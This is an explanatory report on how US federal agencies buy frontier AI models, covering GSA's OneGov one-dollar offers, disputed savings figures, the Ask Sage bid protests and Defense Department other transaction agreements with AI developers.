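# How the US government buys frontier AI: contract routes, one-dollar prices and government-wide deals

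## How the US government buys software, and what changes with AI models

Since 2025, US federal agencies have bought access to frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) mainly by two fast routes. The first is a set of discounted offers that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government, has arranged under a program called OneGov. Several of these offers cost a dollar or less for a whole agency for a year. The second is the Defense Department's use of other transaction agreements, which are binding but do not legally count as procurement contracts. Both routes shorten or skip parts of the ordinary federal purchasing process, and most of the arguments about them are about what those parts were for.

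### An ordinary purchase

A benefits agency that wants software to summarize case files can spend only what Congress has given it. The Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) describes this power as perhaps Congress's most important legislative tool. Each appropriation is for a specific amount, period and purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the research staff of Congress. The agency can usually draw on the money only in portions, often one per fiscal quarter, according to the same service's *The Executive Budget Process*. The Antideficiency Act, whose first provisions date from 1870, forbids agencies to commit more than they have. Congress wanted to prevent what the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls coercive deficiencies, in which an agency used up its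 money early and put Congress under pressure to supply more.

Once it has funding, the agency works out what it needs, including how many files the system must handle, how sensitive they are, and how accurate the summaries must be. In the 2024 paper *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre argues that before going to market, officials should ask whether their own staff could build the system and whether the job requires AI at all. This step protects the agency from buying whatever companies happen to be selling. It also sets the terms of the competition, since companies write their offers to the published requirement and officials must judge the offers by it.

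Then companies compete. The governing statute is the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, which makes "full and open competition" the default, meaning that every responsible company may make an offer. A responsible company, roughly, is one with the money, capacity, track record and integrity to do the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) sets out the seven exceptions:

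- only one responsible company can meet the need;
- the need is unusually urgent;
- the government wants to preserve an industrial or research capability, or to hire experts for a legal dispute;
- an international agreement dictates the source;
- another statute does;
- announcing the need would itself compromise national security;
- the head of the agency finds in writing that skipping competition is in the public interest, and notifies Congress 30 days ahead.

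An agency that uses an exception must usually write a justification, get it approved, and publish it. Larger contracts need approval from more senior officials. In fiscal year 2025, agencies committed about $793 billion through contracts, of which about $278 billion (35 percent) went to contracts awarded without full and open competition. Nearly three-quarters of the money spent under the seven exceptions relied on the first, which applies when only one company can meet the agency's needs.

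The requirement does not cover some purchases, including small purchases under simplified procedures, changes within the scope of an existing contract, orders under many kinds of existing contract, and other transaction agreements. Agencies mostly buy frontier AI through these routes. An agency that accepts a OneGov offer orders from the GSA schedule, a standing list of commercial products with prices already negotiated, so it does not have to run a new open competition.

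Competition takes time, which helps explain the appeal of faster routes. The Congressional Research Service reports that competitive Defense Department contracts awarded from fiscal 2019 through 2022 took an average of 31 days from solicitation to award, but high-value ones averaged 322 days.

The contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, must also find the price fair and reasonable. When there are several offers, comparing them is normally enough. When there is only one, the officer looks at past prices or commercial price lists, or asks the seller for data on its costs. The check is mainly meant to stop the government from overpaying, but the government can choose an offer that isn't the cheapest. The rewritten chapter on negotiated contracts in the *FAR Overhaul*, the current revision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the main rulebook for federal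 contracts), also allows it to weigh price against quality, or to choose the best technical offer whose price is fair and reasonable.

When the officer signs, the agency incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay. Congress's control of spending applies at this point, because an obligation larger than the available appropriation violates the Antideficiency Act. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, an agency that violates the act must report it to the President and Congress and send a copy to the head of GAO the same day.

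A company that bid and lost, or never got the chance to bid, can file a bid protest with the agency, GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims. Filing with the agency or GAO, unlike filing with the court, generally freezes the award while the protest is pending. The court's rulings are binding. GAO can only make recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. GAO (2025) reports that it received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, decided every protest within 100 days and upheld 14 percent of the protests it ruled on. Protesters obtained some form of relief in a larger share of cases, 52 percent, because agencies often back down before a ruling.

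The single refusal that year came from the Air Force, which had asked for satellite terminals that already held a military certification when companies made their offers. It then chose a $180 million offer for a terminal that needed modification and recertification over a fully certified one at $300 million. GAO found the award unreasonable because the Air Force had announced one standard and applied another, and the losing company could have offered a better terminal had it known. The Air Force declined to reopen the contest, citing cost, delay and national security. Work had continued during the protest because the losing company had filed too late to trigger the freeze.

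Last, security staff must approve the system for use. For cloud software, they rely on FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing the security of cloud services, and an agency official then accepts any remaining risk. This step protects the case files and can happen before or after the contract is signed.

### The bodies involved

GSA runs the schedule and says it oversees more than $126 billion in products and services through federal contracts. Developers often sell to the government through a reseller, such as Carahsoft, that holds the schedule contract. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, releases appropriated money to agencies in portions and writes the policies on how they use and buy AI. Its procurement policy administrator is helping to lead the effort to rewrite the FAR.

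The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, does most of its own buying. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the department's 2025 agreements with frontier AI developers.

Two kinds of auditor check the results. GAO works for Congress and can look across the whole government, and it also hears bid protests. Inspectors general work inside individual agencies but investigate them independently.

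### What an agency gets when it buys a model

Eyre divides the AI market into layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and finished applications built on all of these. An agency can buy at any layer. In practice, frontier models reach agencies in three forms, and what the agency pays for depends on the form.

The simplest purchase is a chat product sold by the seat, like an office software license. Before the dollar offers, ChatGPT Enterprise was on the GSA schedule at $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Because the bill depends on headcount, a budget officer can work it out a year ahead.

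With programming access, the agency's own software sends text to the model through an API (an interface between programs) and receives text back, without a chat window. The supplier charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one, usually at different rates for input and output. The benefits agency's bill would be roughly the number of files multiplied by the cost of reading each file and writing its summary. Longer files cost more, and so does running every file twice.

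The third form is a model inside another company's cloud. An agency that already rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can switch on a model there and pay through its cloud bill, generally also by the token. The agency may need little new contracting if its existing contract is broad enough to cover the model. Eyre thinks this convenience hurts competition. Those three companies dominate cloud computing and have close ties to some of the model developers, so an agency's earlier choice of cloud can narrow its later choice of model.

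Sellers combine these forms. OpenAI's September 2026 offer to governments, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), cut a standard license fee of $15 per user per month to zero and took 50 percent off usage, which OpenAI charges for separately.

### Where the ordinary process fits badly

Agencies had some of these problems before frontier models. For years they have rented software that the vendor changes while they are using it, and computing that is billed by use. Both problems are greater with frontier models.

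The most obvious problem is that a contest lasting 322 days can easily end after the companies have replaced the models they entered. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025 in which GSA announced the first dollar offer, and by September 2026 it was offering governments GPT-6 Astra. Agencies therefore want a contract that covers whatever the developer's current model is, and suppliers are happy to sell one. When GSA added Claude to the schedule, it advertised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released," MeriTalk reported.

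Users benefit from these changes to the model, but the changes make the government's checks less reliable, because the model that officials compared, priced and examined for security may not be the one in use six months later. In the satellite case, GAO faulted an award for a product that still had to be modified to meet the announced requirement. A frontier model sold by subscription is, by design, modified after purchase, on a timetable the buyer does not set.

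Costs are also harder to forecast. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that analysts at the firm Gartner have warned that buyers cannot easily predict usage-based bills because vendors are not open about how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, said that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

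In a hypothetical office of 1,000 people, 950 use one unit of tokens a month each and 50 use 100 units each, perhaps because they run automated agents over long documents. The 50 heavy users account for 84 percent of the office's 5,950 units. If another 50 people start using as much, the total rises 83 percent to 10,900 units, even though the office has hired no one. Under seat pricing, the bill would stay the same. A company could decide to pay more, but an agency has a fixed appropriation and a statute prohibits it from exceeding that amount. OpenAI's 2026 offer includes usage estimates and spending controls, which help, but enforcing a spending limit means cutting off people's access.

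Under all three forms, the agency also normally buys access rather than a copy, and the developer decides when to replace or withdraw a version. Eyre proposes writing protections into each contract, such as limits on what a supplier may do with government data and a ban on the fees that cloud companies charge customers for moving data out. Contracting officers have wide discretion to demand such terms, but less when the terms are already set for the whole government. Mike Horton, the acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation until November 2025, objected in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that a contract has to describe the work a particular agency needs done. GSA replied that each agency still handles its own data use, integration and deployment.

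The cheap offers also reversed the usual order of a purchase, in which an agency identifies a need and then looks for a product. When GSA announced the 2026 OpenAI agreement, Laura Stanton, acting head of its contracting arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Trying a tool first is a sensible way to learn what it is good for, but by the time an agency writes its requirement, its staff may already have spent a year getting used to one company's product.

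### From the launch of OneGov to metered prices

- April 2025: GSA launches OneGov, to negotiate prices once for the whole government instead of agency by agency.
- August 2025: GSA announces ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for one year. On August 12 GSA (2025) follows with a $1 offer for Claude, open to all three branches of government.
- Later in 2025: Google offers Gemini at 47 cents per agency, and Elon Musk's company xAI offers its Grok models at 42 cents for 18 months.
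- September 10, 2026: OpenAI and GSA announce the first metered replacement, at half the usual token price, running from October 1, 2026 through December 31, 2028.
- October 27, 2026: GSA announces 40 percent off Claude tokens, with no minimum purchase. The same day, Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, reports that GSA is turning USAi, its shared platform for several companies' models, into a paid service.
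- November 2026: Google's 47-cent offer expires on November 15, and Google extends it to February 28, 2027, its second extension, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

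## The GSA schedule and the OneGov agreements

Nearly every OneGov offer is listed on the GSA schedule. A company can win its own schedule contract or sell through a reseller that has one, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did with Carahsoft for their promotional offers. One Carahsoft contract covers products from more than 300 companies, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision on a protest against the one-dollar ChatGPT offer.

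To add a product, GSA and the reseller sign a modification, an amendment that puts it on the existing contract's price list. GSA's *OneGov IT* page asks companies that want a OneGov deal to fill in a spreadsheet of products and submit a promotional offer. GSA says it judges prices by what agencies already spend, what they have paid before and what the market charges. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with the manufacturer even when a reseller holds the contract. An agency can still try to negotiate a lower price.

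The agency then places its own order and pays from its own appropriation. GSA says the normal ordering rules, which call for quotes and a written record of the choice, still apply to OneGov orders. In practice those rules require little for a one-dollar order, which falls far below the micro-purchase threshold ($15,000 since October 2025). Under that threshold, agencies have long been able to order from any schedule contractor that meets their needs. A second quote for Claude would also have been hard to find, because the one-dollar price was available only on Carahsoft's contract. An agency could compare Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini, or buy all three for a total of $2.47.

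### How ChatGPT came to cost a dollar

GSA added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract in June 2024, and for the next year it was an ordinary catalog item priced per user. In August 2025 GSA and Carahsoft modified the contract again, changing the price list so that an agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. GAO's second *Ask Sage, Inc* decision (2025) records that GSA added Claude in July 2025 and cut its price to $1 the next month.

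GAO's dates differ slightly from those in GSA's publicity. On August 5, 2025, the day before the first one-dollar offer, GSA announced the addition of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule, although ChatGPT had been there for more than a year. GAO's dates are better evidence because they come from the contract modifications.

GSA held no new competition for either offer. The Competition in Contracting Act counts schedule purchases as competitive if the schedule is open to all responsible companies and the orders give the government the lowest overall cost, so changing a price on an existing contract does not normally trigger a new competition. Amending a schedule contract is also routine. Modification 710 added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract, and modification 1153 cut its price. If the numbers run in sequence, GSA and Carahsoft amended the contract more than 400 times in about fourteen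 months. A reseller executive told FedScoop that, despite the press releases, a OneGov deal is still "like any other line item" on the schedule.

GSA nevertheless tells buyers on its website that OneGov agreements come out of competitive processes, which is true only in a loose sense. GSA publicly invited other developers to follow OpenAI's lead, and they did, mostly at lower prices. But it never ran a competition in which it published a requirement for a government-wide AI assistant, took offers to meet it and picked a winner.

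### What the first offers contained

The table draws on GSA's announcements, its May 2026 list *OneGov Agreements* (2026), and Carahsoft's purchase guides for agencies.

| Product | Price | Who could order | Term | Limits | After the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | Any federal body | August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026 | No programming (API) access; advanced models unlimited for 60 days only | No automatic renewal; sign a paid agreement or lose access |
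| Anthropic, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Civilian agencies, Congress, the courts | To August 10, 2026, later September 30 | Haiku and Sonnet models only | Access ends; no renewal price stated |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | All federal agencies | 12 months; order by February 28, 2027, after two extensions | 1,000 users as standard, more at no cost | Renewal at a per-user price |
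| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency or bureau | All federal agencies | 18 months, to March 14, 2027 | Higher rate limits and FedRAMP-aligned version need an upgrade | None stated |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | All federal agencies | To March 31, 2027 | None stated | None stated |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Free for the first year | All federal agencies | Part of a 36-month agreement | None stated | Discount blended with Microsoft 365 |
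| Amazon Web Services, cloud and AI | Up to $1 billion in credits, shared among agencies | Civilian agencies | To December 31, 2028 | Credits for migration, modernization and training | None stated |

Meta is not in the table because its Llama models were already free to download when GSA announced an arrangement for them in September 2025. GSA's May 2026 list has no entry for Meta.

Perplexity sells an AI search service that runs on several companies' models. In November 2025, it became the first AI company in the program to sign directly with GSA. OneGov's founders had wanted to deal directly with manufacturers from the start, and GSA calls its continuing use of resellers a transition period.

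The one-dollar ChatGPT offer covered only the chat product, so an agency that wanted to connect a model to its own software had to buy that access separately, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Enterprise to U.S. government agencies* noted at the time. GSA described the unlimited use of advanced models as lasting "an additional 60 day period", which suggests it came at the end, but Carahsoft's guide puts it at the beginning. The guide also lists credit packs for agencies that want more use, and training and support packages priced by number of users. The "one year" offer had a fixed end date, so an agency that signed up at the start of June 2026 got four months.

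The terms of Anthropic's offer also differed from the announcement. GSA promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models with continuous updates". Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative* repeats that promise but limits the offer to Haiku and Sonnet, which leaves out Opus, the larger and more expensive model Anthropic was selling at the time.

Sources also disagree about whether Claude cost $1 per agency or $1 per user, a difference of $1 versus $100,000 for a department with 100,000 employees. GSA's original announcement says per agency, but its lists of May and August 2026 say per user. The lists are probably wrong. The May list also priced ChatGPT at $1 per user, which contradicts everything else GSA has said about that offer, and by August GSA had corrected the ChatGPT entry but not the one for Claude. Carahsoft, the reseller, wrote "priced per organization" in both its first guide and *GSA OneGov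 Initiative*, the guide it issued after the extension. An Anthropic help page gives a price of "$1/month" for Claude for Government only, without saying whether that covers a user or an agency. The best reading is $1 per agency for the whole promotional period, because the reseller's terms and GSA's announcement agree with each other and with GAO's account of the contract.

GSA (2025) called the Gemini offer "valid through 2026", while Carahsoft's guide gave September 30, 2026. The dates differ partly because ordering the product and using it had separate time limits. In *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, an article on Carahsoft's site, Khalsa (2026) says that agencies ordering by the September deadline would pay 47 cents for their first 12 months. If Google kept that rule when it extended the deadline, an agency that orders in February 2027 could keep the price until early 2028.

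GSA can also remove a company from the schedule quickly. On February 27, 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA announced that it was removing the company from the schedule and from USAi. The head of GSA's contracting arm said that Anthropic's OneGov deal was terminated, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). A federal court blocked the order on March 26, and GSA then restored Claude (GSA, 2026). Agencies therefore could not count on the one-year price lasting the full year.

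By November 25, 2026, only some of the first-round offers remained. GSA's *Buy SI* price table (SI stands for "super intelligence") still listed Gemini, Grok and Perplexity at under 50 cents per agency, but ChatGPT and Claude had moved to discounted per-token pricing.

### How many people got access

Birgit Smeltzer, who runs GSA's IT products office, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people (Government Executive, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, 2026). The buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State. Health and Human Services was the first to take the ChatGPT offer. If all the orders were for products priced at a dollar or less, the base fees totaled at most about $120.

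An agency that orders ChatGPT for a dollar gains access for its whole staff, including people who never open it, so availability doesn't measure use. MeriTalk's *GSA’s OneGov Initiative Saved $1.1B in First Year* reported nearly the same number, 3.4 million, as "users" across 70 government organizations, but Smeltzer's wording is more careful and more plausible. The government employs roughly two million civilians outside the Postal Service, so the 3.4 million must include other groups, such as military personnel or contractors, or count some employees twice because their agency ordered two products. GSA's announcements don't break the number down.

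The companies have published little about actual use. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). When the dollar offer began a year earlier, The Decoder put the number of federal employees using ChatGPT at about 90,000. The comparison suggests that use had grown a great deal, although the later figure includes state and local employees, whom the offer did not cover.

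GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that agencies could try several companies' models on one platform before choosing what to buy. GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, described a OneGov order as the ideal next step for an agency that had experimented there. But by May 2026 only several thousand employees had used USAi, so most of the 3.4 million people with access to a OneGov product can't have compared models there first. That is unsurprising, because the dollar offers made it almost as cheap to roll out a product to a whole department as to test it. GSA began charging for USAi in the autumn, which makes it a less obvious place to start.

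### The claim of $1.4 billion in savings

GSA's estimate of OneGov's savings rose from $800 million in an early count to $1.1 billion after the first year and about $1.68 billion in September 2026. GSA attributed about $1.4 billion of the latest figure, more than four-fifths, to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

The AI figure comes to $400 per employee, more than double the $191 a year that agencies had been paying per ChatGPT Enterprise user on the schedule. Even if agencies would otherwise have bought ChatGPT for all 3.5 million employees at $191 each, the savings would have been about $669 million.

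The higher list prices of other products could account for the difference. Anthropic's help page lists Claude for Government at a standard price of $60 per user per month, or $720 a year. Google Cloud (2026), in a price sheet for British government buyers, listed the standard edition of Gemini Enterprise at $35 a month, or $420 a year, which is close to GSA's $400. GSA may also have counted an employee with access to both ChatGPT and Gemini as two avoided purchases. Any of these methods could produce a total near $1.4 billion, but GSA did not state in its savings announcements which prices it used, how it counted people or what it assumed agencies would have bought.

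The last of these matters most. The table shows the savings under different assumptions about what agencies would have done without the offers.

| What agencies would otherwise have bought for a year | Savings |
|---|---|
| Gemini at the $420 list price for 3.5 million people | $1.47 billion |
| ChatGPT at $191 for 3.5 million people | $669 million |
| ChatGPT at $191 for 1 million people | $191 million |
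| ChatGPT at $191 for 90,000 people | $17 million |

The first two rows are right only if agencies would have paid full price for everyone who now has access, including people who don't use the product, which is very unlikely. In August 2025 only a small fraction of these people were using ChatGPT, and an agency buying hundreds of thousands of seats would have demanded a discount. OpenAI's head of government sales, Felipe Millon, told FedScoop that the largest departments could expect better prices than a commercial customer because of their size. The last row is probably too low, since agencies were keen to adopt AI and would have bought more seats as the year went on. A figure in the low hundreds of millions of dollars seems more defensible than $1.4 billion, but without GSA's data this is only a guess.

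GSA officials partly conceded the point when they told MeriTalk, in *GSA Says OneGov Is Saving Hundreds of Millions*, that the savings came largely from "cost avoidance", meaning spending that agencies would supposedly have incurred and did not. That does not mean agencies had $1.4 billion left over to return or spend on something else. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, offered a better test in FedScoop, which is whether a deal gets you something you need for less than you were willing to pay. Few agencies had to decide what ChatGPT was worth to them while it cost a dollar, so their orders now that OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token will be better evidence of what they are willing to pay.

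### The Ask Sage protests

The dollar offers also undercut smaller companies already selling AI to the government. One of them, Ask Sage, is a small business in Bentonville, Virginia, that sells generative AI tools. Carahsoft had offered Ask Sage's products since September 2024, on the same schedule contract as ChatGPT and Claude. On August 15, 2025, nine days after GSA announced the ChatGPT offer, Ask Sage filed protests with GAO against both dollar deals. It asked for the immediate termination of the parts of Carahsoft's contract covering those deals.

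Ask Sage mainly objected to the price, arguing that an unlimited license for $1 a year was inconsistent with commercial practice. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said that federal rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on an established catalog or the market. He accepted that GSA could negotiate volume discounts, but told Washington Technology, "I don't know how these got past legal reviews at GSA" (*Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025).

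Ask Sage also argued that the offers would lock agencies into particular vendors and hinder full and open competition later. It said that ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without federal security authorization, and that Claude did not meet export-control requirements for military technology. The security claim had some basis, since OpenAI was not on FedRAMP's list of authorized services when Ask Sage filed, and ChatGPT Enterprise received a low-level authorization only in early 2026. Ask Sage also challenged the 47-cent Gemini offer after GSA announced it. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reported that the new protest raised the same basic issues, along with a complaint that the deals were inconsistent with GSA's OneGov strategy.

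GAO dismissed the ChatGPT and Claude protests on December 18, 2025, in decisions B-423826 and B-423827. It found, for two reasons, that it could not hear the case, so it did not decide whether the price was lawful, whether the products were secure enough or whether the offers would cause lock-in.

First, the law lets GAO hear complaints about how an agency awards a contract, or proposes to award one. Changes to an existing contract are generally "contract administration", a matter between the agency and its contractor that GAO does not review. The one-dollar price was a change to a contract Carahsoft already held, and Ask Sage conceded that it wanted to undo that change.

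An exception covers modifications that go beyond the scope of the original contract. Without it, an agency could avoid competition by awarding a small contract and then adding unrelated work. After GSA asked for dismissal, Ask Sage argued that the dollar offers were a "material" expansion of this kind. That argument might have got Ask Sage past the first obstacle, but GAO never considered whether it was right because of the second.

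To protest, a company must be an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft and had not sought the contract. It replied that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic "in the same competitive channel", since Carahsoft sold all three companies' products under one contract. GAO accepted that the dollar offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but held that a supplier's lost sales are not the direct economic interest the rules require.

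The result is awkward because Ask Sage could lose business from a change to Carahsoft's contract, which it could sell through, but could not challenge the change. Carahsoft did have a direct interest in the contract, but it had agreed to the new prices and was selling the products, so it had little reason to object. The rules on standing have a reasonable purpose, since a single schedule contract with hundreds of suppliers and modifications could otherwise produce constant litigation.

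### Who could bring a challenge

A company that sells a competing AI product and holds or is seeking its own schedule contract would be a better-placed challenger. It could argue that GSA should have held a competition for a government-wide license and that it would have made an offer. It would still have to show that the modification went beyond the scope of Carahsoft's contract, which would be difficult because ChatGPT and Claude were already on the contract and a lower price does not obviously create new work. Its best argument would be that an unlimited license for every agency is different in kind from the individual seats sold before. GAO has not ruled on that argument. GAO generally requires a protest within ten days of the company's learning the grounds for it, so the time to protest the August 2025 offers has long passed.

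A schedule contractor could instead protest an individual agency's order, arguing that the agency broke the ordering rules. But so few requirements apply to a one-dollar order that the contractor would have little to challenge, and winning would stop only that agency's purchase.

The Court of Federal Claims is not an easy alternative to GAO. In August 2025, the appeals court above it held that a challenger there must also be an actual or prospective bidder. The lower court's statute sounds broader than GAO's authority, because it covers alleged violations of law "in connection with a procurement". The ruling went against Percipient.ai, another AI software company, which wanted to supply its product under a larger contractor's agreement. Ask Sage would have faced much the same objection in court.

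The companies most likely to meet these tests also have the least reason to sue, because other large resellers depend on GSA for business and the leading developers have OneGov deals of their own. GSA's inspector general, GAO's auditors or a congressional committee could examine the prices without having to show lost sales. They could criticize a contract but could not give Ask Sage the cancellation it wanted.

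## Other transaction agreements for frontier AI

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, signed other transaction agreements (OTAs) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OTAs are not procurement contracts, so the FAR does not govern them. Congress gave DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, the authority to use them in 1989, and later extended it to the whole department and from research to prototypes and production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit of the department's use of them, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". OTAs are meant to attract companies that avoid military work because of its accounting rules, slow awards and claims on their intellectual property.

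### What the law allows

Section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code covers agreements for basic, applied and advanced research. Section 4022 covers prototype agreements, which pay a company to build something or try it out. It also lets the department buy the result of a successful prototype in quantity, through either another OTA or a standard contract. The department cannot use section 4022 for production without a prototype first.

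An official who wants to sign a prototype agreement must meet one of four conditions, which appear in the U.S. Code under the title *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
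- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A company legally counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has done no defense work subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Those standards do not apply to ordinary commercial sales, so a very large company can qualify. GAO's audit lists Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in OTA money over four years. The frontier AI developers probably met the first or second condition easily.

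Larger agreements need more senior approval.

| Expected cost, with all options | Who approves | Required finding | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | Any official with authority to sign | One of the four conditions holds | None |
| Prototype, $100 million to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | The authority is also essential to the project's success | None |
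| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | The authority is essential to critical national security objectives | 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior acquisition official, such as an under secretary | The same, and the prototype met the rules | At the time of award |

Each AI agreement, at $200 million, falls in the second row, assuming the department treated the ceiling as the expected cost. The four ceilings total $800 million. However, *Prototype Other Transactions*, the department's guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains its buyers, counts each agreement separately, so the 30-day notice to Congress did not apply.

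Congress has recently made these approvals easier to get. Before the defense authorization act of December 2024, agreements in the second row needed approval from the senior procurement executive, and those in the third needed it from an under secretary of defense. In section 4022, the next act, in December 2025, changed only the spelling of a job title, according to the amendment history kept by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. That act made larger changes elsewhere in the law that are relevant to production.

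### What falls away

OTAs are exempt from many of the statutes and rules on soliciting offers, publishing notices, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Competition in Contracting Act does not apply, but section 4022 requires officials to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves them to decide what is practicable. Officials do not have to collect certified cost data or hold the company to the cost accounting standards.

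Other transaction agreements (OTAs) lack some of the protections in standard contracts unless the parties negotiate them back in. Under a standard contract, the government can terminate when it chooses, but the company generally cannot. Defense officials told GAO that some OTAs let either side withdraw. Procurement ethics rules and limits on spending appropriated money still apply to OTAs.

An agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must normally include a clause giving GAO access to the company's records. A company is exempt if in the past year it has signed no other agreement that gives the government audit rights. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the requirement after notifying Congress and GAO.

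### Openings, Tradewinds and the 2025 memo

A company can get an OTA through a commercial solutions opening. The department publishes a broad description of a problem, companies answer with short papers or presentations, and reviewers judge each idea on its merits. Officials then negotiate an OTA or a standard contract with the companies they choose.

CDAO runs a variant for AI and data products called the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace. A company submits a video pitch of about five minutes, and if government reviewers approve it, the product is listed in a catalog as "awardable". This review counts as a competition, so any defense office can then open negotiations with the company without holding another one. Companies in the catalog may therefore never compete directly for a particular job.

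In a memo of March 6, 2025, *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to use its software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software in quick increments, and made commercial solutions openings and OTAs the default within it. Previously, officials on that pathway could choose whichever kind of contract they thought best. An executive order of April 9 added a general preference for OTAs across defense purchasing. Neither document could change the statute, so an OTA still has to involve a prototype and meet one of the four conditions.

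### Ceilings and money

OpenAI's $200 million prototype agreement came first. DefenseScoop reported it in June 2025, and a CDAO official said that more would follow. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced all four awards and said it had made them under its own authority.

The $200 million figure in most headlines is a ceiling on what the department may pay, and it does not commit the department to spend anything. When the department signed with OpenAI, it obligated $1,999,998 from its fiscal 2025 research budget, about 1 percent of the ceiling. It obligated the same amount on July 14 to AIQ Phase LLC, under another $200 million agreement for "prototype frontier AI capabilities", according to a copy of the award notice in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). AIQ Phase is probably the company through which xAI took its award, since the date,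 terms and value all match, but the notice does not mention xAI. If the department also obligated this amount to Anthropic and Google at signing, its initial commitments across the four agreements totaled about $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

The public database entries can make the agreements look too small. HigherGov, a service that republishes federal contract data, lists the OpenAI agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, a hundredth of the announced ceiling. Since the award, the department has raised that value by one dollar, apparently for bookkeeping, and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027, making it a two-year agreement. The department may have committed more money than the entry shows, particularly for classified work, so $2 million is best read as the amount the public record confirms.

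Spending can also stay far below an agreement's ceiling for years. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. After technical problems and cuts to the program, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025, or 6 percent of the ceiling.

A high ceiling helps officials because, once they have approval for $200 million, they can add work by amending the agreement, without choosing a supplier again. The company can propose more work under the ceiling, but the ceiling does not guarantee orders for the full amount.

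### Prototyping a product already on sale

Within weeks of the July awards, any federal body could order ChatGPT for a dollar. In announcing the awards, CDAO noted that many defense staff already had access to commercial models through other channels, including an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage, which later protested the dollar offers.

Section 4022 counts "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes" as a prototype project, along with demonstrations of operational utility and business processes. A prototype can therefore be a new use of an existing product, and nearly any first military use of a commercial model would qualify.

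The agreements covered more than subscriptions. The Intercept sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototype tools for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence, and that all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. CDAO described the work as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. According to a passage reposted by the AI Now Institute, the companies also had to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" about future models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubts that the developers are as good at such forecasting as the contracts imply. An agency could not have ordered any of this from the one-dollar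 price list, so the prototype label is at least partly accurate.

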